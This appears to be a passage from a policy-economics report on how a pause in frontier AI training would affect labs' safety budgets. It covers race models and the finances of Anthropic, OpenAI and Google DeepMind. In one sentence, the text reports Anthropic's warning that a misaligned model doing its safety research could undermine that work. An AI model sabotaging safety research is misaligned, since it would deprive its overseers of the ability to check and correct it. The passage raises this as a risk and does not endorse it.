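Race models represent rivals directly, whereas the spending model treats them as a background condition. In the best-known race model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus s, and the team with the highest score wins.

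The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. Suppose one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and in that case it now faces an extra risk of disaster, which costs it ε ÷ n. No team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the cost:

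s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. Two teams half as hostile to each other would choose complete safety. When each of two fully hostile teams knows its own skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks.

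In this model, once the race stops, cutting safety adds risk without helping a team win, so every team chooses complete safety. A pause therefore removes a reason to skimp on safety. But it doesn't give the lab a reason to hire anyone, and we can infer little about the lab's safety budget, because precautions in the model slow a team down but require no spending.

The race may also have paused rather than ended. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. They chose the unsafe option more often when behind and less often when ahead. People playing a game are not companies, but the result fits a plausible worry that a lab already behind would use the pause to prepare to catch up.

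### Newer race models

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) changes the 2013 result by showing that profit-seeking rivals may hold back without being forced to. In its model, two firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed, g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm goes above the threshold, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capabilities and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

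Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown. If it is above (1 − g)α, holding back is stable and a race in which both firms always go at top speed is not. Between these values, either outcome is possible. For example, with α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 when safety research advances at half of top speed (g = 0.5). If it advances at 0.9 of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to make firms hold back.

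In one example from the middle range, a leader that slows down alone earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing, so it races too. Safety progress is free in this model, and nobody decides how much of it to buy. If firms had to pay for it, each would be tempted to let the other pay, much as in the joint restart above.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a two-player race in which the winner takes almost everything and a catastrophe hits both players, whoever causes it. Each player therefore faces the same loss from a catastrophe whether it waits or goes ahead, so a larger potential catastrophe doesn't slow the race at all. Tan finds that making the responsible player pay for the harm would restore caution, as would sharing the prize.

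The two models differ mainly on whether waiting protects the player who waits. Tan assumes that the rival will keep accelerating, while Fudenberg and Koh let firms observe each other and respond. Tan's assumption seems closer to the truth for a lab that pauses alone. Fudenberg and Koh's seems better for a pause that binds every lab and that labs can verify. In that case, a lab's own safety work has a real effect on whether the lab survives, which would give even a purely selfish lab some reason to pay for that work.

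Competition may reduce what safety spending achieves. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three racing labs with three labs that follow a common limit on capabilities research. It assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at the start, taken from a published scenario, so the comparison matters more than the absolute numbers. If every racing lab has to raise safety's share of its computing from 5% to 25%, the labs race harder in response, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. With the same safety share and a common limit on capabilities research, it falls to about 4%. Because the model leaves sales out of the labs' goals, the racing labs leave no computing for customers, which is unrealistic. It is still believable that a given amount of safety research does more good when no lab can use the added safety as an excuse to go faster.

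*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. When there are few competitors, extra resources can make development safer. By the same logic, a growth stall that left a handful of leading labs poorer could slow them down but make their AI less safe, while in a crowded market the same loss could reduce the risk.

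### Labs run by people with convictions

The main objection to all these models is that the people who run the leading labs have strong beliefs about AI and don't simply maximize profit. The spending model can include this through O. If the owners in the example cared much more about alignment research, so that O was 400 instead of 60, the lab would spend $590 million on it in normal times and $490 million in an open-ended pause. That is a cut of 17%, compared with 40% for the less committed owners. Owners with strong convictions can thus preserve much of the budget after other motives have gone, as long as the lab has money to spend.

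But convictions don't always lead to more safety research. A leader who believes the world will be safest if their own lab stays ahead might cut alignment research during a pause to fund preparations for the restart. Delaney and colleagues note that even if leaders sincerely want to reduce large-scale risks, it is unclear which kinds of research they would choose. The founders' views may also count for less as a lab sells more of itself to outside investors, unless its legal structure protects their influence.

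It is also hard to judge from executives' statements how strong these convictions are. A leader who calls for industry-wide safety rules may be acting on principle. But Bueno de Mesquita points out in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a self-interested company could also want such rules, because they would remove the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. An open-ended pause would reveal more. If a lab with no release to work toward kept spending far more on alignment research than its customers, lawyers and recruiters could justify, it would be doing so mostly because its owners cared or because the law required it.

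## Company accounts: labs that live on sales and investors

A lab's owners can protect alignment research during a pause only while the lab can pay its other bills. Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so outsiders can now estimate how long it could do this. OpenAI is still private, and much of what the public knows about its finances comes from investors who talk to reporters.

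### Anthropic's sales and costs

Anthropic's sales grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). The company passed its 2025 total in the first three months of 2026.

| Anthropic, 2026 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
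| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

The computing cost for the third quarter comes from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors. The two earlier figures follow from Sacra's nine-month total and its ratio of revenue to computing cost. The adjusted margin leaves out stock pay and charitable gifts that cost the company no cash.

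In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) quotes the two main reasons Anthropic gave for its third-quarter loss. The company spent $5.0 billion, about half of the quarter's computing bill, on short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year ones. It also took a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity.

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year. About $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Investors held notes that could convert into shares, and as the shares gained value, Anthropic had to record a larger liability. The adjustment used no cash, so it doesn't affect how long the company could fund a pause.

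Research takes most of the computing. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 on serving customers, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Its whole computing bill for those six months was about $8.9 billion by Sacra's figures, which leaves $6.5 billion, or 73%, for research and other uses. (Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone. That is more than the whole bill, so it probably includes researchers' pay.)

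Staff cost much less. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculates an average cost of $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year. Much of this seems to be stock pay. An adjusted margin of 15% means an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, $3.1 billion better than the actual result. The donation charge explains $2.0 billion of the difference, so stock pay was probably about $1.1 billion. If Kabir's $1.7 billion includes stock pay, as compensation totals normally do, employees receive nearly two thirds of their pay in shares.

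Because paying in shares uses no cash, Anthropic's cash position has been stronger than its profits. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. At the end of September it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company had raised $141 billion in total, so it had spent very little of its investors' money.

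The share sale then nearly doubled this reserve, to roughly $250 billion before fees. Anthropic received $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from seven technology companies that bought shares privately: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC (Anthropic, 2026).

### Bills for computing up to 2045

Anthropic's compute commitments are several times its reserve. In November 2026 the company raised its figure for purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

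In the third quarter, Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of a little under $40 billion a year. It has committed to almost twice that for the coming year, and to an average of about $117 billion a year for roughly the three years after that.

Some of these obligations are firmer than others. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their capacity, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). But it pays only as they deliver the capacity, so a data center that opens a year late also delays the payments. Another $213.8 billion, about a quarter of the $895.4 billion total, comes with conditions or rights to cancel, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The total leaves out a further $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay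 for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic has to order capacity years before it knows what customers will spend. If it orders too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. In December 2025, he said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts.

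Even a cautious plan for low growth assumes some growth. Anthropic told investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for these commitments. A long pause could easily push revenue below the company's 10th percentile forecast, particularly if the forecasts assumed a steady supply of new models.

### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI loses far more on its operations than Anthropic. Its revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, according to the Chinese business journalist 刘 (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.80 for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter, compared with about $1.03 for Anthropic in its loss-making third quarter.

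Some OpenAI shareholders were disappointed with revenue growth of 18% in a quarter, which was far too slow for the company to catch up with Anthropic as they had wanted. Their complaints became public in August, on the same day that chief executive Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had paused part of its training. The pause didn't cause the slow growth, which came before it.

Sales then picked up. Landymore gives a growth figure of about 50% for the third quarter, which would put that quarter's revenue at roughly $10 billion. Annualized revenue then reportedly stalled at about $50 billion in the autumn, but OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing", according to Fortune. Both descriptions can be true, since second-quarter revenue annualizes to about $27 billion. OpenAI's sales had therefore nearly doubled since the spring, even if they had recently stopped rising.

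Two months of flat revenue would matter little to a profitable company, but OpenAI has an expected cash shortfall of $45 billion for 2026. At that rate, the $20 billion funding round it was trying to complete would last a little over five months. If its revenue halved from $50 billion to $25 billion and its costs stayed the same, the yearly shortfall would grow by $25 billion. The valuation OpenAI seeks from private investors is down to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

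### What a pause would do to costs and sales

A lab that stopped training would use far fewer of its chips but would still have to pay for most of them. Anthropic could let its short-term contracts run out and would probably spend less on training data and outside testing, but its multi-year contracts would continue. A lab that rented all its computing by the hour could save most of its training budget in a pause, but Anthropic has been moving toward long contracts because they are cheaper per chip.

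Sales are much less secure than costs. About 79% of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, and Kahn notes that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. The five largest customers bring in about a quarter of revenue. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future business, less than three months of sales at the third quarter's rate.

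Customers can also switch fairly easily. Many companies use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and, according to Sacra, move work between them as new releases change which model is best for a task. If Anthropic paused alone, it would have no new release to win back the work it lost.

Prices are another problem. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At a steady rate, the cost halves roughly every three months:

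months to halve = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 3.2

After a six-month pause, a competitor could match the paused lab's best model on a given test for about 28% of what it would have cost when the pause began. If prices fell as fast, customers would have to use 3.6 times as much AI for the lab's revenue to stay the same.

So far, falling prices have cost Anthropic much less than this. Nolan reports that discounts and price cuts on new models reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or around 5% of second-quarter revenue. One reason is that customers keep moving to better, more expensive models. Anthropic charges $10 for a million tokens (pieces of words) generated by its mid-range model Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. In a pause, the most expensive model would get older without a replacement, and competition would gradually push its price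 toward those of the cheaper models.

The cost of AI could keep falling during a pause, because developers could still train smaller models that do the same work for less, though not more capable ones. The paused lab could also serve each customer with fewer chips. But its commitments are fixed in dollars, so it would benefit only if it found buyers for the freed capacity.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would add to the pressure. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and American hosting companies now offer it to customers who want to keep their data in the United States. The coding company Cursor built one of its models on an earlier version of Kimi. If the best open-weight models are six months behind a lab that pauses, and their developers keep training, customers could get roughly the same abilities from any hosting company about six months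 later, for little more than the cost of the computing. If those developers also pause, the lab keeps its lead, although prices may still fall as everyone's models become cheaper to run.

### A pause in numbers

Suppose Anthropic had stopped training more capable models at the start of October 2026, with the money from the share sale already in the bank. Revenue either stays at its third-quarter rate or immediately halves. Computing costs follow the company's published commitments, with payments after the first year spread evenly through 2030. Staff and other costs stay at their third-quarter rates, excluding the donation charge.

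| $ billions a year | Revenue flat | Revenue halved |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 68 | 34 |
| Staff | 7 | 7 |
| Other costs, excluding computing | 16 | 16 |
| Computing commitments, first year | 71 | 71 |
| **Shortfall, first year** | **26** | **60** |
| Computing commitments, later years | 117 | 117 |
| **Shortfall, each later year** | **72** | **106** |
| $250 billion runs out in | November 2030 | July 2029 |

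If revenue stays flat, Anthropic has $224 billion left after the first year, enough for another 3.1 years. If revenue halves, it has $190 billion left, enough for another 1.8 years.

These dates are rough. The calculation treats stock pay as cash and ignores interest on the reserve, both of which make the dates too early. It also ignores taxes and the extra $150 billion or more of expected computing payments, which makes the dates too late. The cancellation rights could matter more. If Anthropic could cancel a quarter of its payments after the first year, its money would last past 2030 with flat revenue and until early 2030 with half the revenue.

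An end to revenue growth would threaten Anthropic's finances whatever the cause. The pause itself saves so little that the flat-revenue column applies equally to a growth stall without a pause. To cover its costs in the later years, Anthropic would need revenue of about $140 billion a year, roughly twice its third-quarter rate.

Still, a pause of six months or a year would not force Anthropic to cut anything. Even with half its revenue, it would end the first year with about three quarters of its money. Managers would probably act well before the cash ran out, since they would know about later bills and would find it easier to renegotiate with suppliers or raise money while they still had plenty. But a lack of cash would not justify cutting the safety budget in the first months of a pause.

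The safety payroll hardly changes any of these dates. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of its safety staff, so the figure of 300 used here is an assumption. It is well above what Olson's estimate from March 2026 implies, because the company has since grown to about 5,300 employees (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). At the company's average cost per employee, 300 people would cost about $385 million a year, which is about 0.5%, or two days, of the first year's computing commitments. Dismissing them all at the start of the pause would make the money last about eight days longer with flat revenue and about four days longer with half the revenue.

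### What Anthropic has told investors

A company offering shares has to warn buyers about the risks, and Anthropic's warnings cover safety, rivals and the possibility that revenue stops growing. Anthropic does not expect revenue to keep growing at recent rates and wrote that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all".

A pause by Anthropic alone would surprise shareholders more than an industry-wide one. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but wants other measures to slow development to apply across the industry. He also thinks its core business plan is what the company calls "closing the loop", in which AI systems increasingly improve their successors, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A pause on training more capable models would interrupt that plan. If the whole industry paused,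 Anthropic could at least tell shareholders that its rivals had stopped too.

The same plan may soon increase the need for safety work. In the November amendment, Anthropic wrote that it might "imminently" reach the point, defined in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, at which AI dramatically accelerates progress. Rijo explains that reaching this point could trigger extra safety rules. If Anthropic paused just afterward, it might have to meet those rules before resuming, which would add to the cost of restarting.

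Anthropic also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the kind of technology it sells, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It warned that Claude does a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. A lab short of money might be tempted to replace safety researchers with cheaper AI agents, and Anthropic has in effect told its shareholders why that could be dangerous.

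Anthropic also gave a commercial reason to keep funding safety. Many employees joined because of the company's safety mission, and Anthropic warned that if they came to doubt it, morale could suffer, people could leave and hiring could become harder. If cutting 300 safety jobs led even 100 engineers elsewhere in the company to resign, Anthropic would lose their knowledge and have to replace people who together cost about $128 million a year.

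None of this is a promise. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they have good reason to mention every risk without ranking them. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

### How investors influence the safety budget

Investors are more likely to ask a lab when it will make a profit, or why a competitor is growing faster, than to ask it to dismiss its alignment researchers. If they leave managers to find the savings, a hiring freeze or a smaller research budget can shrink long-term alignment research without any investor having mentioned it.

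This pressure is strongest when a lab needs to sell new shares, as OpenAI does now. Selling $20 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion gives new investors about 1.6% of the company. At half that valuation, they get twice as much, at the expense of existing shareholders. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to look like it is growing in the months before each funding round, and a long pause would make that difficult.

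Anthropic has enough money to be less responsive for a few years. Its offering also suggests that short training halts don't frighten investors much. Three months after halting some of its riskier training, it sold shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had estimated in an amendment to its prospectus. The evidence is weak, because buyers knew that training had resumed and that revenue was still growing quickly. If the shares had sold for half as much, Anthropic would have raised about $59 billion instead of $118 billion. In the example with half the revenue, its money would then run out about seven months earlier.

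Lenders can also put pressure on labs. Anthropic had $14.8 billion of unused credit at the end of September. Banks commonly require a borrower to keep a minimum amount of cash or stay below a set level of debt, and a lab close to either limit has to cut costs quickly, starting with those it can control. This matters little to a lab with $250 billion in cash, but it could matter a great deal to one with a smaller reserve.

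The suppliers that bought $26.0 billion of Anthropic's shares sell chips, memory or cloud computing, so they gain when Anthropic expands and could lose orders in a long pause. Their shares carry no votes, but if Anthropic paused training and asked Google or Microsoft to let it pay its bills later, either could ask for something in return, such as a date for resuming. But a supplier would have little reason to oppose alignment research that used its chips, and might prefer it to a canceled contract.

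When a lab pays employees partly in shares, a falling share price directly affects its safety budget. If shares make up nearly two thirds of pay, a halving of the share price cuts pay by about a third. Making up the difference in cash would cost Anthropic about $125 million a year for 300 safety staff and more than $2 billion a year for the whole company. It could afford either, but compensating only the safety team would be hard to justify to everyone else. The effect would also vary by employee. Someone who received shares years ago, when Anthropic was worth far less, would still be rich after a halving and could afford to leave, or to stay for reasons other than money.

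### Are safety staff too cheap to be worth cutting?

Safety staff cost little, but that may not protect their jobs. The $2.0 billion that Anthropic recorded in one quarter for matching donations is about five times the assumed yearly safety payroll, so dismissing the safety team would be unlikely to rescue the company.

But managers cut the costs they can control. If contracts fix the computing bill, any cuts have to come from the remaining $23 billion a year of staff and other costs. In the example with flat revenue, even eliminating all of that would not close the first-year gap of $26 billion. Layoffs in such a company would serve mainly to gain a little time and to show investors that managers were acting. A safety team has no special protection from such layoffs, and managers often find it simplest to cut every team by the same percentage. A 20% cut across Anthropic would save about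 $1.4 billion a year, including $77 million from the safety team. The low cost of safety staff is a good reason to exempt them from such a cut, but it is weaker evidence that managers will do so.

Payroll is only part of the cost of safety research. Anthropic estimated that safety received 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026. If that share is typical, and if computing was split between customers and research in the third quarter as it was in the first half, safety experiments use about $1.7 billion of computing a year, more than four times the assumed payroll.

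During a pause, the real cost of that computing depends on who else wants it. If one lab pauses alone, its rivals are still training and might pay well to rent its spare chips, where its contracts allow subletting. The lab then gives up rental income on every chip it uses for alignment research. A joint pause would remove those customers and make alignment research cheaper just as money became harder to raise.

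Product safeguards can also cost a lab revenue. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, though some had broken commercial terms that have little to do with safety. At the third quarter's rate, that revenue is worth $3.4 billion to $4.7 billion a year, about nine to twelve times the assumed safety payroll. In a bad year, enforcing the rules less strictly could bring in far more money than dismissing the people who enforce them would save, and it would leave the safety headcount unchanged.

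## Company accounts: labs owned by a larger company

Google pays for Google DeepMind's research, so DeepMind could still pay its staff if it lost every outside customer. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Anthropic made a small operating loss in the same quarter. But DeepMind has almost no money of its own, so its safety researchers depend on what Google's managers want to fund.

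### How Google pays for DeepMind

Part of the lab is a British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, which must publish accounts every year. The accounts leave out the lab's work in California, but they show where the British company's revenue comes from. According to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements*, revenue in 2024 was £1,325 million, all from other Alphabet companies, which it charges for research at a price that includes a margin. Revenue was 19% higher than expenses in 2024 and 10% higher in 2023, so DeepMind's profit depends mostly on the price Alphabet sets within its own group.

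In earlier years Google covered DeepMind's heavy losses with loans. BNN Bloomberg reported that DeepMind owed its owner £883 million at the end of 2018. *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (Thomson, 2020) reports that Google waived a £1.1 billion loan the following year. DeepMind made its first profit in 2020, when its revenue more than tripled. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* mentions a suspicion of "creative accounting". The move to profit made little difference to the researchers, since Google paid for their work before and after the change.

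| DeepMind Technologies Limited, £ millions | 2018 | 2019 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 103 | 266 | 1,527 | 1,325 |
| Staff costs | 398 | 473 | 826 | 1,012 |
| Profit or loss | −470 | −477 | 113 | 174 |

DeepMind's revenue fell by £202 million in 2024, but the cost of its research staff rose by 22%. Its non-staff expenses fell from about £564 million to £102 million because other Alphabet companies charged it less. Such a change can simply move a cost from one Alphabet company to another, so outsiders could easily miss a real cut in DeepMind's computing.

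DeepMind has very little formal independence. Another Alphabet company owns its only share, and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who then ran the lab, was not one of its two directors. Other Alphabet companies formally employ its workforce. They also owed DeepMind £459 million at the end of 2024, roughly five months of staff costs. This sum included DeepMind's cash, which is held in a pool shared across the group. Anthropic has no parent company, so it can spend its reserve without a parent's approval.

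Google has promised to support DeepMind financially, but only for 12 months at a time. The latest promise in the published accounts ran from July 2025, and the 2018 accounts included a similar one. The promise lets the directors tell creditors that the company can pay its debts, but Google could halve the alignment team without breaking it.

### Safety staff during the job cuts of 2023

Alphabet announced in January 2023 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, roughly 6% of its workforce. DeepMind's expenses still rose 38% that year, from £1,010 million to £1,391 million. DeepMind attributed the increase to higher staff costs.

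DeepMind's main team for long-term alignment research also grew. Three of its researchers, Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan, wrote in August 2024 that the team, which also tests models for dangerous capabilities, had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. They did not give a headcount, but these rates would make the team about 90% larger than at the start of 2023.

The pattern continued through 2024, when Google's UK arm reduced its headcount from 7,422 to 7,029, according to City AM, while DeepMind's staff costs rose. The comparison is rough because higher pay may explain much of the increase, and some of DeepMind's researchers may be on the UK arm's payroll.

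So Alphabet protected the lab while it cut jobs elsewhere, and the safety team grew about as fast as the lab's total costs. There is no sign that Alphabet favored safety over DeepMind's other research. The episode is weak evidence about a pause, because in a pause DeepMind would be the part of the company that had stopped. At the time of the job cuts, it was the part managers most wanted to expand, since ChatGPT had appeared two months earlier and Google was trying to catch up.

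Information about 2026 is much poorer. Olson's estimate implies about 170 safety staff, but that includes Anthropic's. Google also has people outside the lab who do safety work. On a call with investors, Alphabet described a team that helps test DeepMind's models, develops safeguards with the lab and monitors products after launch. A speaker on the call added that "everybody at Google is working on Responsible AI", which doesn't help establish a headcount. Google would still need this team if DeepMind shrank, so product safeguards are probably less likely to be cut than alignment research in a bad year.

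### Alphabet's profits and its bills

A parent company may protect a lab because it has other sources of income. When Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google, the lab gained "a parent company that prints cash", according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). Most of that cash does not come from selling AI models. Alphabet earned more than 70% of its 2025 revenue from online advertising, according to the *Risk Factors* in its annual report.

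In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operations generated $42.3 billion in cash, but it spent $51.4 billion on data centers, chips and other equipment, leaving a shortfall of $9.1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026). Alphabet had already raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June, according to Gerut's *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026).

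The company expects this capital spending to rise from $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027. If its operations kept generating cash at the third quarter's rate, about $169 billion a year, it would need another $131 billion in 2027. The gap will probably be smaller because its profits are growing. Still, Alphabet now depends partly on investors, as product-funded labs do, and its shares fell by nearly 13% the day after the results. For a researcher who receives half their pay in shares, as in the earlier example, that is a pay cut of about 6.5%.

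The shortage is largely a choice, however. If Alphabet had spent $24 billion on equipment, as it did a year earlier, it would have had about $18 billion left over in the quarter. A pause would give its managers a good reason to build fewer data centers. They could not cancel everything, because Alphabet has $924.4 billion of purchase commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). That is slightly more than Anthropic's total, but it equals less than two years of Alphabet's revenue, while Anthropic's total equals about thirteen years of its own.

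A stall across the whole AI market would hurt Alphabet in several ways. It owns shares in two of DeepMind's competitors, Anthropic and SpaceX. Investments of this kind brought it a gain of $99.0 billion in the second quarter and a loss of $8.7 billion in the third, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). These changes are on paper, but Alphabet could sell shares to raise cash, and it would get less for them in a slump. Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar backing for other companies' data centers and power equipment. Rijo explains that Alphabet would have to pay some of these companies' bills if their tenants could not. The tenants are most likely to fail in the kind of market in which DeepMind would need help. Anthropic, one of Google's large cloud customers, might also be unable to pay for everything it has ordered.

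### The same pause at two labs

Suppose a lab has annual revenue and costs of $5 billion each, and the costs include $300 million for safety. It pauses training and loses half its sales, but its costs stay the same. The lab could be independent, or it could belong to a company with a hundred times its original revenue. That company's figures are close to Alphabet's, whose third-quarter results annualize to revenue of $510 billion and an operating profit of $162 billion.

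| $ billions a year | Independent lab | Same lab inside a larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Company revenue before the pause | 5 | 500 |
| Company operating profit before the pause | 0 | 160 |
| Revenue lost in the pause | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Share of company revenue lost | 50% | 0.5% |
| Company operating profit or loss after the pause | −2.5 | 157.5 |

The independent lab has to halve its costs or find $2.5 billion a year from investors or savings. With $5 billion in the bank, it could last two years. The larger company loses about 1.6% of its profit and could cover the lab's losses for as long as it wished. Closing the safety teams would cover 12% of the independent lab's shortfall but raise the larger company's profit by only about 0.2%.

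The parent therefore has very little financial reason to cut safety, but it also has little reason to pay attention to it. An independent lab's safety budget is large enough for its chief executive and investors to know about. At a company with costs of $340 billion, a routine reorganization could eliminate a $300 million safety budget without the decision reaching the board, and the people who made it might know nothing about alignment research.

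For Google, 1% is also a misleading measure of what is at stake. Nobody outside the company knows how much revenue depends on DeepMind, because Search and Google's cloud services also use its models. In its published results, Alphabet reports the cost of its central research on frontier models separately, as an "Alphabet-level" activity, rather than charging it to either business. One advantage for the lab is that the head of Search can't improve the division's reported profit by cutting DeepMind.

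If Google paused alone and a tenth of its search revenue went to companies with better AI, it would lose about $25 billion a year, ten times the loss in the example. Investors already worry about this. Gerut reports that growth in search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third, and quotes one investor's fear of "AI cannibalizing the franchise". Google could easily afford to pause alone, but its managers would face heavy pressure to end the pause early.

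A pause that bound every lab could even help Google. Its rivals' chatbots would stop becoming more capable, so the threat they pose to Search would grow more slowly. Alphabet might then be comfortable with a long pause. That would keep money available for DeepMind's safety teams, but Alphabet would have less reason to fund them as a way to get new models released.

### Rivals inside the company

In a pause, DeepMind's safety researchers would probably find it harder to keep their computing power than their salaries. Google's cloud business doubled its revenue to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and more than a third of that was operating profit. Alphabet as a whole has $567.7 billion of signed contracts for future business. If DeepMind stopped a large training run, Search, advertising and the cloud business, which has paying customers to serve, could probably use many of the idle chips.

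In a joint pause, idle chips might make alignment research cheap for Anthropic, but Google has customers waiting for chips, so every chip that DeepMind's researchers used would mean lost sales. Economists who study conglomerates have long disagreed about whether head offices send money to the divisions that can use it best or to those with the most influence, and a paused lab could lose funding in either case.

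A parent can also reorganize a lab at any time. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet, did not appoint a new chief executive for the lab. Its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over daily operations and reports directly to Pichai.

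In *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said the lab was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step" in a longer trend. Google disputes this, and told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and control over its research. The engineers' account fits better with the new leader working in California rather than London. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) likewise describes Google bringing its AI leadership together to develop Gemini faster.

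None of this was a decision about safety, but it matters for safety because Kavukcuoglu took over a lab that had missed three release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro, and he will be judged on whether the next models arrive on time. During normal competition, that gives him a reason to move researchers and chips toward capabilities. A pause would ease the pressure, but he and Pichai would still decide how to divide those resources. DeepMind's British accounts state a mission to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", but no outside shareholder invested in DeepMind because of it, whereas Anthropic's shareholders knowingly invested in a public benefit corporation.

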